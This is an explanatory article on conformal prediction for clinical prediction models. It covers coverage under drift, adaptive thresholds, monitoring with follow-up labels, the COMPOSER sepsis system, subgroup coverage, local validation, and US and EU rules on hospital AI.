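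Stronger feedback also requires more data. The number of cases needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about 4 times as many cases as L = 0, and L = 0.9 about 100 times as many. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such setting unless its prediction sets include every possible answer.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. It uses two hypothetical hospitals where patients' real risk responds to the predicted risk. The real risk is always slightly higher than predicted at the first hospital and slightly lower at the second. If both models predict 50%, the real risks might be 50.1% and 49.9%, which are almost impossible to tell apart. But with repeated retraining, the predictions climb to 99.9% at the first hospital and fall to 0.1% at the second. Unless we know which hospital we are dealing with, a method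 is safe only if it lists both outcomes.

These are worst-case results, and the worked examples are about lending and people who game a classifier. A hospital has no obvious way to measure L without trying several models on its patients. The theory allows the population to depend on the model but not on the threshold, although doctors may also react to the prediction sets, which depend on the threshold. The theory's most useful advice is that the hospital should finish changing the model before it collects the calibration cases.

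### Patients and labels that change over time

Coverage can fall at a single site within a year or two. *Longitudinal Digital Phenotyping of Traditional Chinese Medicine Constitution* (Huo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used routine health examinations of older adults in two communities in Deyang, China, to predict constitution types, the categories that traditional Chinese medicine uses to describe a person's general state of health. The researchers trained their models on records from 2017 to 2023, set the conformal thresholds on records from 2024, and tested them on records from 2025 and early 2026.

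With a 90% target, coverage was 83% for predicting one type, phlegm-dampness, and only 70% for predicting whether a person had any type other than "balanced".

The mix of labels had changed a lot, which probably explains much of the larger shortfall. About 60% of all records since 2017 were labelled balanced, compared with 23% among people who joined in 2025 or 2026. The database doesn't identify the assessors, so it is hard to tell whether the people or the labelling had changed.

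Huo and colleagues call the conformal results exploratory. The labels come from a questionnaire and a clinician's confirmation and are not diagnoses of disease. 6,558 people appear in both the calibration and test periods. This overlap would normally make the two periods more alike, so coverage for new people could have been even lower.

Monitoring the inputs is a poor way to tell how much coverage has changed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares eight supply-chain classification tasks as the COVID-19 pandemic began. All eight underwent the same shift over time, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Standard tests detected a shift in every task, but their results were almost uncorrelated with the size of the loss (a correlation of at most 0.19). The paper suggests treating a model's reliance on mainly one input as a warning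 sign instead, though eight tasks are too few to establish this.

### Updating the threshold

The simplest response to drift is a rolling window, in which the hospital regularly recomputes the threshold from its most recent labelled cases. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes one such method, which uses a window of fixed length.

It is hard to choose how many months of recent cases to include in the calibration window. Suppose a hospital labels 50 cases a month, and drift lowers the coverage of any fixed threshold by half a percentage point a month. A four-month window has 200 cases that are two months old on average, so coverage is about one point too low, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A 20-month window has 1,000 cases, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.9 points, but the cases are ten months old on average, so coverage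 is about five points too low.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate after every case instead. If α is the error rate that the hospital wants and αₜ is the one it uses for patient t, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts, and Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. With a 10% target, a miss lowers the next error rate from 10% to 9.55%, which makes the next set slightly larger. A correct set raises it by 0.05 points. Nine correct sets therefore cancel out one miss, and the method settles where one set in ten is wrong.

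The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the patients at all. Over T patients,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds because the error rate the method sets can't go far outside 0 to 1. Once that rate drops below zero, every set includes all the answers, so nothing is missed and the rate rises again. If the rate starts at 10% and the step is 0.005, the bound after T patients is 181/T. The share of misses could still be 18 percentage points from the target after 1,000 patients, and 1.8 points after 10,000. The method usually does much better than this worst case, but a clinic that sees ten patients a week would take almost two years to reach 1,000.

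Coverage can average 90% over a year and still be poor for part of it, as when it is 94% for eleven months and 46% for one. A useless method that listed every possible answer for nine patients in ten and none for the tenth would also meet the long-run target exactly. A larger step shortens the periods of poor coverage, but it makes the prediction sets swing between too large and too small.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show four for which ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well on all 12, and for those four its coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance. Stock markets are an easy setting in one respect, because the true value becomes known every day.

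Later work aims at better coverage over short periods. The 2021 paper's result on this assumed that the size of the shift was known, the data followed a particular kind of random process, and the model was never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops all three assumptions as unrealistic, but still needs a smoothness condition to turn its bound into a statement about coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reacts faster by revising past prediction errors, and keeps the same long-run guarantee. If the population is stable, constant adjustment only adds noise. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), shrinking the steps at a suitable rate then lets the threshold settle without losing long-run coverage.

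### How many follow-up cases reveal a fall in coverage?

A hospital that keeps its threshold fixed still needs to check it. If true coverage is c and the hospital has m labelled follow-up cases, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/m).

When true coverage is 90%, the standard error of measured coverage is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.3 points with 500. A fall to 85% is therefore hard to detect with 100 cases. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when 16 or more of the 100 prediction sets miss the true answer. It will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time if coverage is still 90%, and will detect a fall to 85% only about 43% of the time. With 500 cases and an alarm at 62 or more misses, it would detect that fall about 95% of the time.

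Much larger failures are easy to detect once a hospital has labelled a few of its own patients. Eniolade recommends coverage as an alarm because it fell from 97% to 22% when the kidney models moved from India to Boston. With coverage that low, a hospital checking 20 labelled patients would find four or five correct prediction sets instead of the expected 18 or so.

Regular checks also produce more false alarms. A monthly test with a 4% false-alarm rate has a 39% chance of at least one in a year. A sequential test of exchangeability avoids this by treating the checks as a series of bets:

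1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. When a new patient's outcome arrives, rank their nonconformity score among all the earlier ones. If the patients are exchangeable, the score has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth, whatever happened before.
3. If it is in the top tenth, multiply the stake by 1.5. If not, multiply it by 0.944.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

The bets are fair, so if nothing has changed, the stake stays the same on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every patient and still keep its total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If 15% of new scores are in the top tenth, the alarm goes off after roughly 250 patients on average, and if 20% are, after roughly 90. These figures assume a large pool of earlier scores. If the pool is small, the new patients soon make up much of it, and their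 high scores no longer rank as unusually high.

All these checks depend on labels, which can arrive late. If a unit treats ten patients a day and the outcome is survival after 30 days, it will treat 300 patients after a sudden change before the first of them reaches day 30. Adaptive conformal inference has the same delay, because it adjusts only after a label shows whether the prediction set contained the true outcome. Collecting labels can also be slow, since a clinic that labels 25 cases a month needs 20 months to reach 500.

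The first labels to arrive are also unrepresentative. A hospital records a death when it happens but has to wait the full 30 days to record a survival, so the newest outcomes include too many deaths. It can avoid this by waiting until everyone admitted in the same week has reached day 30, but this lengthens the delay. Okunola describes the same dilemma in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*: true outcomes may not be readily available, but indirect monitoring may miss changes that matter to patients.

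### A conformal system in live use

COMPOSER is a conformal system that hospitals have used on real patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER compares a patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients from the development data before making a prediction. If the patient resembles neither group closely enough, it returns "indeterminate". This happened for about 20% of the prediction windows of non-septic patients and 8% of those of septic patients.

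COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to screen out unfamiliar cases. It doesn't give doctors prediction sets with a locally calibrated coverage level, so its record provides little evidence of how well such sets maintain their coverage in practice.

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego on December 7, 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital over the next five months, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The study was not randomised, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one site.

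The hospitals use a dashboard to track whether the median of each input stays within its usual range. Every two weeks, the team also checks COMPOSER's sensitivity (the share of septic patients it flags) and positive predictive value. The model is to be retrained under a plan agreed in advance if performance drops below set limits, which had not happened when the study appeared. Boussina and colleagues do not report checking conformal coverage.

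The two-week checks can detect only fairly large changes. The published totals average about 110 septic patients and 110 alerts every two weeks. With sensitivity near 80% and positive predictive value near 20%, each estimate has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

The alerts may also influence the labels. The study counts a patient as septic only if doctors drew blood cultures and gave at least four days of antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. An alert that prompts cultures and antibiotics could help a patient meet this definition, which would make the alert look correct. If early treatment prevents the organ dysfunction, the same alert could look like a false alarm. Steady performance figures are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if someone assessed sepsis independently of the alerts.

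Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases as a trigger for changing the model. Tracking this rate requires no labels, so it could quickly reveal a broken data feed or an unfamiliar group of patients. However, it would miss a change in outcomes among patients whose data look familiar.

The system has also changed. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, a later version for the same health system. It lowers the alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 and uses clinical notes to help decide cases with scores between 0.5 and 0.75. After an upgrade like this, a hospital that relied on a conformal threshold would have to rescore its calibration cases with the new version, but the outcomes of those cases would still reflect care under the old version.

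## Which patients can an average guarantee leave unprotected?

A hospital's prediction sets can have 90% coverage overall and still miss the right answer for nearly half the members of a small group. Suppose the dermatology clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have dark skin, and the developer trained the model mostly on photographs of light skin. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 874 of the 950 light-skinned patients (92%) and 26 of the 50 dark-skinned patients (52%). The total is 900 of 1,000, so the clinic meets its 90% target.

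In the worst case, every miss falls on the same group. If that group makes up a share π of all patients, then

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − α/π.

With a 90% target, a group that makes up half the patients must have at least 80% coverage, and a group that makes up a fifth must have at least 50%. If a group makes up a tenth or less, the minimum is zero, so the prediction sets could miss the right answer for every member. Labelling more patients for calibration brings overall coverage closer to 90% but leaves the dark-skinned patients at about 52%.

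### Why no method can promise coverage for each individual

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients. A patient would prefer a range that is right 95% of the time for people with their exact age, symptoms and family history.

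Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at almost every value of the inputs without assumptions about the data. A method that did so for every population would have to give intervals that are infinitely long on average at almost every value. The only exceptions are values that many patients share exactly, as when a model uses only sex and smoking status.

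Even a large calibration set usually contains nobody with exactly the new patient's inputs. Other patients' outcomes are informative only if similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, and the method can't assume that.

A hospital might settle for 95% coverage in every group, however defined, that makes up at least 10% of its patients. It could achieve this by raising its overall target to 99.5%, because even if all the misses fell on one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and they require at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19.

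### Thresholds for groups chosen in advance

The task becomes feasible if the hospital names a limited number of groups beforehand. Mondrian calibration then guarantees the target coverage in each group, if the group's calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable. At the dermatology clinic, dark-skinned patients would get a more lenient threshold and larger sets. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) applied this method to forecasts of brain volume. Population-wide bands missed the target coverage in most patient groups, while group-specific bands consistently reached it.

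Calibrating each group separately requires calibration cases from every group, at least nine per group for a 90% target. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the smallest group had 32 cases and the largest had 355. At that target, the standard deviation of coverage is about five percentage points for a group of 32 and 1.6 points for a group of 355.

Combining patient characteristics also multiplies the number of groups. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) reports a test that calibrated every combination separately. With 1,000 cases, the sets were nearly useless because almost all of them contained all four possible answers. Even with 5,000 cases, the sets averaged 1.5 answers, compared with 1.1 for a single shared threshold.

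In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate thresholds in Alzheimer's research. In two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people, they forecast measurements such as brain volume and memory scores up to four years after a single visit. A forecast counted as correct only if every measurement fell inside its band.

The shared threshold did worst for people whose disease was hard to predict. In the first cohort, coverage was 82.5% for people with severe scores on a dementia scale, against a target of 90%. That figure has a standard error of six points because it comes from only 40 test visits. But across all the groups defined by genetic risk or severity, coverage averaged 6.1 points below target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). Coverage for groups defined by age, sex, education or race was on target on average, but it was about five points short for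 people aged 80 or over and up to nine points short for those with little schooling.

Separate thresholds often made coverage worse because the groups were too small. Coverage for people with severe scores fell to 77.5%. When a group was too small to give a finite threshold, Zhong and colleagues used the largest available score instead. With n cases, this gives coverage of only n/(n + 1), or 80% with four cases. At a 95% target, coverage for people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, was 95.6% with the shared threshold and 57.8% with separate ones.

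The paper's headline figure, that population-wide bands failed high-risk groups in 57 of 68 comparisons (84%), seems too high. Its breakdown gives failure rates of 44% for shared thresholds and 71% for separate ones. The 57 probably includes every comparison in which either method failed.

Zhong and colleagues' main fix was to train the model ten times, so that each patient could be used for calibration with a version that had not been trained on that patient's data. This increased the typical group from about 17 visits to 78, and coverage for people with severe scores reached 90%, with bands about twice as wide. The fix doesn't help a hospital with an imported model, which can already calibrate on all its local cases.

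The other repair is more useful to such a hospital. It never sets a group's threshold stricter than the shared one, so an unlucky draw of calibration cases can't lower a small group's coverage. But it can't make up for missing data. People with both APOE4 and severe scores had only about 12 calibration cases, and their coverage stayed near 91% against a 95% target.

### Gains that shrink at individual hospitals

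Separate thresholds may improve coverage for a group overall but not at each hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* tested this with models that predict death in hospital from data collected on the first day of intensive care. The eICU part used 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals, and the MIMIC-IV part used 58,879 patients in six care units of one hospital. The groups were again patients with and without a particular measurement, such as urine output.

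They first pooled the test patients from all hospitals and measured how far coverage was from 90% in the worse of the two groups. Separate thresholds reduced this gap in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. When they instead computed the gap at each eICU hospital and averaged the results, the improvement shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 for logistic regression and from 1.2 to almost zero for a neural network. For XGBoost, separate thresholds narrowed the gap by 0.3 points in the pooled analysis but widened it by 0.2 in the hospital average.

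For example, suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, and urine output was not recorded for 900 patients at A and 100 at B. The table shows coverage for the patients with no recorded urine output.

| Threshold | Hospital A (900 patients) | Hospital B (100 patients) | Both together | Average distance from 90% at the two hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 86% | 94% | 86.8% | 4 points |
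| Separate | 89% | 99% | 90.0% | 5 points |

The separate threshold looks perfect when the patients are pooled, although it made the average hospital slightly worse. This is partly because Hospital A supplies nine-tenths of the group, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the improvement there. If both hospitals counted equally, average coverage would be 90% with the shared threshold and 94% with the separate one, and the shared threshold would look better.

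The other cause is that errors cancel out in the average. With the shared threshold, one hospital is four points below the target and the other is four points above it. The equal-weight average therefore also matches the 90% target, but the errors don't offset each other for patients at either hospital.

In the eICU data, weighting explained the reversal for XGBoost, and cancellation explained most of the lost improvement for the other two models. The reversal is weak evidence of harm, because the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two methods gave different sets to only about 1% of patients. The decomposition matters more because it applies to any method evaluated on pooled patients. A shared threshold can fail for a whole hospital in the same way, as happened with Shahid's brain-tumour scans.

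### Coverage among patients who died

A much larger failure occurred in the same study with XGBoost and separate thresholds for the measurement groups. Overall coverage in eICU was 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had "dies" in their prediction set. Between 8% and 11% of the test patients died, depending on the hospitals tested, so listing only "survives" for every patient would have given coverage of about 90%, and XGBoost came close to doing that.

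A model can rank patients well and still have low coverage among those who die. XGBoost and logistic regression had almost the same AUROC (0.884 and 0.879), but XGBoost's prediction sets included "dies" for only 16.1% of the patients who died, compared with 88.5% for logistic regression. The logistic regression's training gave deaths and survivals equal total weight, which raised its predicted risks. Multiplying XGBoost's predicted odds by four before calibration raised its coverage among deaths to 59.3%, while the ranking of patients and overall coverage barely changed.

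Giving each outcome its own threshold raised XGBoost's coverage among deaths to 90.3%, and about a quarter of all patients got a set with both outcomes. But the 90.3% was an average across risk levels, and among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risks, none of those who died had "dies" in their set. Calibrating separately for each combination of risk level and outcome raised coverage of these deaths to 91.6%, but 63.7% of all patients then got both outcomes.

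### A lung-cancer model that released the wrong patients

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined what happens when a hospital acts on such sets. Their models predicted whether patients with lung cancer would die within two years. If the set contained only "survives", the system released the patient without review. A doctor reviewed everyone else, including patients with an empty set.

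The researchers had trained the models on one cohort and tested them on another with 123 patients, 28 of whom died (23%). They repeatedly split the second cohort into 31 patients for correcting the predicted risks, 31 for setting the threshold and 61 for evaluation. The correction changed only the intercept, to match the lower death rate.

For the model based on clinical data, the correction cut the share of patients who needed review from 100% to 42.5%, while average coverage hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system now released 39% of the patients who later died. With a death rate of 23%, that is about 9% of all patients. The overall miss rate was also 9%, so almost every miss was a patient who died. Coverage among deaths was 61%, close to the 56% minimum from the formula at the start of this section.

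The correction lowered the predicted risks, which raised the nonconformity score of "dies" for every patient. The highest scores then mostly belonged to patients who died, and a 90% target allows the threshold to exclude about the highest tenth. A correction that improves the probabilities on average can therefore make the prediction sets more dangerous by leaving "dies" out of the sets for patients who die.

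With or without the correction, a second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, so the correction was not always the cause. Both results are imprecise, because each evaluation set had only about 14 deaths and the release rate varied widely between splits.

Separate thresholds for the two outcomes reduced the share of dying patients whom the clinical model released without review to 1.7%, but doctors would have had to review 95.6% of all patients. The 31 calibration patients included about seven deaths on average, but a finite 90% threshold requires at least nine. With 61 calibration patients, nearly every split had at least nine deaths, yet the review rate was still 85%. Li and colleagues conclude that the hospital's data included too few deaths to justify releasing many patients without review, which seems right.

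### Skin lesions and patient demographics

In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) used prediction sets to compare how well a skin-lesion classifier served different patients. They set one threshold with an 80% target for a collection of images from mostly white patients, then examined the results by age and sex. Most sets contained one or two diagnoses. In all three age ranges and for both sexes, the true diagnosis was among the two most probable for 80% to 100% of the images in each lesion class.

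They present this as a way to measure fairness, but they do not report coverage for any age group or either sex. Small sets don't prove that a model works well for a group, since a model that is confidently wrong also produces small sets. The study provides even less evidence about ethnicity. The second collection, from a Korean hospital, had a different set of diagnoses and no record of age or sex, so differences between the two collections could have many causes besides ethnicity.

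In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) propose a separate threshold for each skin type. They use Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of about 16,600 photographs labelled with six skin types, from lightest to darkest. They argue that disease frequency really differs between groups, so forcing a model to make the same predictions for each would be misguided. In this collection, 15.4% of the images of the lightest skin type show a malignant condition, compared with 9.6% for the darkest.

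The collection has far fewer images of dark skin, so the thresholds for patients with dark skin are the least reliable. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) tested a method that doesn't use skin-type labels. The method narrowed the coverage gap between skin types about as well as separate thresholds did, or better, and its results varied less. That is encouraging for hospitals that don't record skin type, but the method doesn't guarantee coverage for each type.

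### Should a hospital use separate thresholds?

The case for separate thresholds is strongest when one kind of mistake is much worse than the others, as when a clinic uses prediction sets to rule out melanoma. It is weaker when the aim is to treat demographic groups fairly. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran three randomised experiments in which paid volunteers classified examples with or without prediction sets. The sets improved accuracy more for some groups of examples than for others, and this inequality was greatest when coverage was equal across groups. They argue that this happens because a model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage on groups that are harder to classify, and larger sets help people less. They recommend equalising the average set size across groups instead.

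The volunteers were not doctors making diagnoses, and the experiments counted all mistakes equally. If dark-skinned patients have 52% coverage, shortening their sets to match everyone else's would leave out the correct diagnosis even more often. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to treat equal coverage as proof of fairness. A model that is more accurate for the disadvantaged group would improve both coverage and set size.

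The main practical objection is that small hospitals don't have enough cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) points out that the groups most in need of their own calibration are often the smallest. If the dermatology clinic wanted a separate 90% threshold for each of seven diagnoses in each of six skin types, it would have 42 groups. It would need at least 378 labelled patients (nine per group), or 4,200 for 100 per group, even if all the combinations were equally common.

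A small clinic might therefore use a separate threshold for melanoma and a shared one for the other diagnoses. With fewer than nine confirmed melanomas, the model can't rule out melanoma for any patient, nor should it with so little evidence.

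## Who requires local checks, and can hospitals carry them out?

None of the main US or EU rules on medical AI requires a hospital to keep a local calibration set, and none requires a coverage guarantee. At most, they recommend that hospitals evaluate a model on their own data. Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they evaluate at least some of those models this way, but independent hospitals do it much less than members of larger systems.

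### One outside test, or a test at every site?

Researchers usually test a clinical model on patients from the source cohort and then on a dataset from somewhere else, which is called external validation. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue against the common assumption that a model that passes this second test is safe to use anywhere. Researchers often choose the outside dataset because it is available, not because it resembles the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also depend on how a hospital operates. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to question how that was possible.

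They propose that each hospital test the model itself:

1. Run the model on the hospital's historical records, if it has suitable ones.
2. Run it in silent mode, where the software records predictions without showing them to staff, and compare them with what happened to the patients.
3. Fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period.
4. Put it into use and repeat the test regularly.

To test the tuned model or set a conformal threshold for it, the hospital needs cases it did not use in the third step.

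Nigam Shah, one of the co-authors, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that a model is "guaranteed to behave differently in a new context" unless it relies solely on biological inputs. That exception seems too broad, because Mehrtens and colleagues worked with images of tumour tissue, which are biological inputs, and still found that coverage fell at new clinics.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) agree that one external test proves little, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. But they still want more external studies, as well as a local study before a hospital starts using a model.

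One of their examples shows why both are useful. Researchers tested a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. At a new site, the expected range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, and the AUROC would probably be between 0.63 and 0.87. A single external validation would have produced only one ratio, without showing how widely it varies between sites. A hospital still has to count its own deaths to learn where it falls in that range.

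The case for repeating the test is just as strong. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 its average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline over the decade, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

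Local tests can miss problems that outside tests would probably catch. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures that had similar patient characteristics, scanners and order priorities, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The network had apparently learned a good deal from how hospitals handle patients with suspected fractures. Those patterns would keep raising its score in tests at the same hospitals until the hospitals bought new scanners or changed how they order X-rays.

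*From bedside to bench* defends external validation more firmly, calling it essential for any tool used beyond the place that developed it, though it agrees that no tool is ever fully validated. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, in which the amount of validation depends on how widely a model will be used and what happens if it is wrong. A model that one hospital builds for itself may need only local and silent testing at first, but by that standard an imported model also needs external validation.

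The practical objections to relying on local tests are cost, small samples and the lack of a common standard. A small hospital may need years to collect the 100 or more events that statisticians recommend for checking calibration. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural hospitals also lack the money, technical infrastructure and dedicated staff to validate models.

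Youssef and colleagues set no pass mark for local checks, so two hospitals could measure the same calibration error in the same model, and one might withdraw the model while the other kept using it. If they also used different measures, nobody could combine their results to find out whether the model was failing everywhere.

Local validation is still worth doing despite these objections, but they are good reasons to keep outside studies too. A hospital that can't collect enough cases has to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere, and a study of 24 sites is much better evidence than a study of one site.

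### What US rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products that count as medical devices before companies can sell them. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

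The changes can differ between hospitals, so a manufacturer could use such a plan to recalibrate its model at each site. The manufacturer is not required to do this, and the plan covers only the changes it makes, not those a hospital makes itself.

Once a device is in use, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but they have no general duty to measure its accuracy at every hospital. The FDA has sought input on how organisations evaluate devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

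Many of the risk scores in hospitals' record software have never gone through FDA review. For these, the more relevant rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for electronic health records. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the data the tool learned from, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Performance on local data was also on the list, but a developer could mark it as unavailable.

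ONC is dropping this requirement, along with the developers' duty to apply risk management to such tools. It finalised the change on October 26, 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from 34 in the proposal. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, with a few parts following on January 1, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The old requirement therefore still applies in early December.

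In its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC justifies the cuts as reducing the burden on developers and promoting innovation. In *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, Pennic (2026) puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

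For a hospital that wants to calibrate locally, losing the label may matter less than it first appears, because the hospital could never have worked out its own coverage from figures on how the model performed elsewhere. The loss still matters, because a description of the training data could help the hospital find out whether the model was trained on any of its patients. If it was, the hospital should not calibrate on those patients. Hospitals will now have to ask vendors for this information, preferably before signing a contract.

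The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the hospital can tune or validate it on a sample that represents its own setting. Such a sample is the closest any of these documents comes to a local calibration set. The guidance also advises hospitals to monitor the tool after launch. But it is voluntary, and it specifies no sample size, measure of calibration or minimum coverage.

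Pathologists are more specific about what a local test involves. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* reports that the College of American Pathologists distinguishes verification, a technical check on curated data, from validation, which tests the whole process on real patients' specimens in the working laboratory. The review adds that the test cases should match the site's patients, staining methods and scanners. These requirements also make sense for a calibration set, although the test cases here are used to measure accuracy rather than to set a threshold.

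### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on developers. The training, validation and testing data for a high-risk system must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A developer could probably meet this requirement with data from similar hospitals in the same country. The Act doesn't require labelled cases from every hospital that buys the system.

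Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and monitor it after sale. Hospitals must monitor how it operates and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. These are evaluation and monitoring requirements, which a system could meet without producing prediction sets.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

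### How many hospitals test models on their own data?

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the federal government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems. Of those, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data and 15% didn't know whether anyone had, which leaves about 3% that said nobody had. Of the same hospitals, 74% had tested for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch.

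Resources make a large difference. The testing figures in the table appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
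| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading record software | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses other record software | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

*Share of US hospitals in 2024. The last three columns are shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI.*

The gap widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. But independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive AI. Multiplying the columns suggests that about a fifth of all hospitals in each group use it without reporting accuracy tests on most of their models.

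The survey probably overstates how much local checking hospitals do. About half of hospitals responded, usually through a chief information officer, and nobody verified the answers. The question covered data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could say yes because a larger one in the same system had run the test. That test is weak evidence that the model works at the small hospital, because a threshold can work for a group of hospitals and fail at one of them.

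The question also listed sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy. A hospital could measure both without checking whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Still, any hospital that has actually run such a test already has the labelled cases it needs to calibrate the model.

A study of the 2023 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals test for accuracy. That is close to the 63% that Chang and colleagues report for hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2023, a share that rose to 71% in 2024. The share that tested at least a few barely changed, from 80% to 82%, so the difference between 61% and 82% is not a one-year rise.

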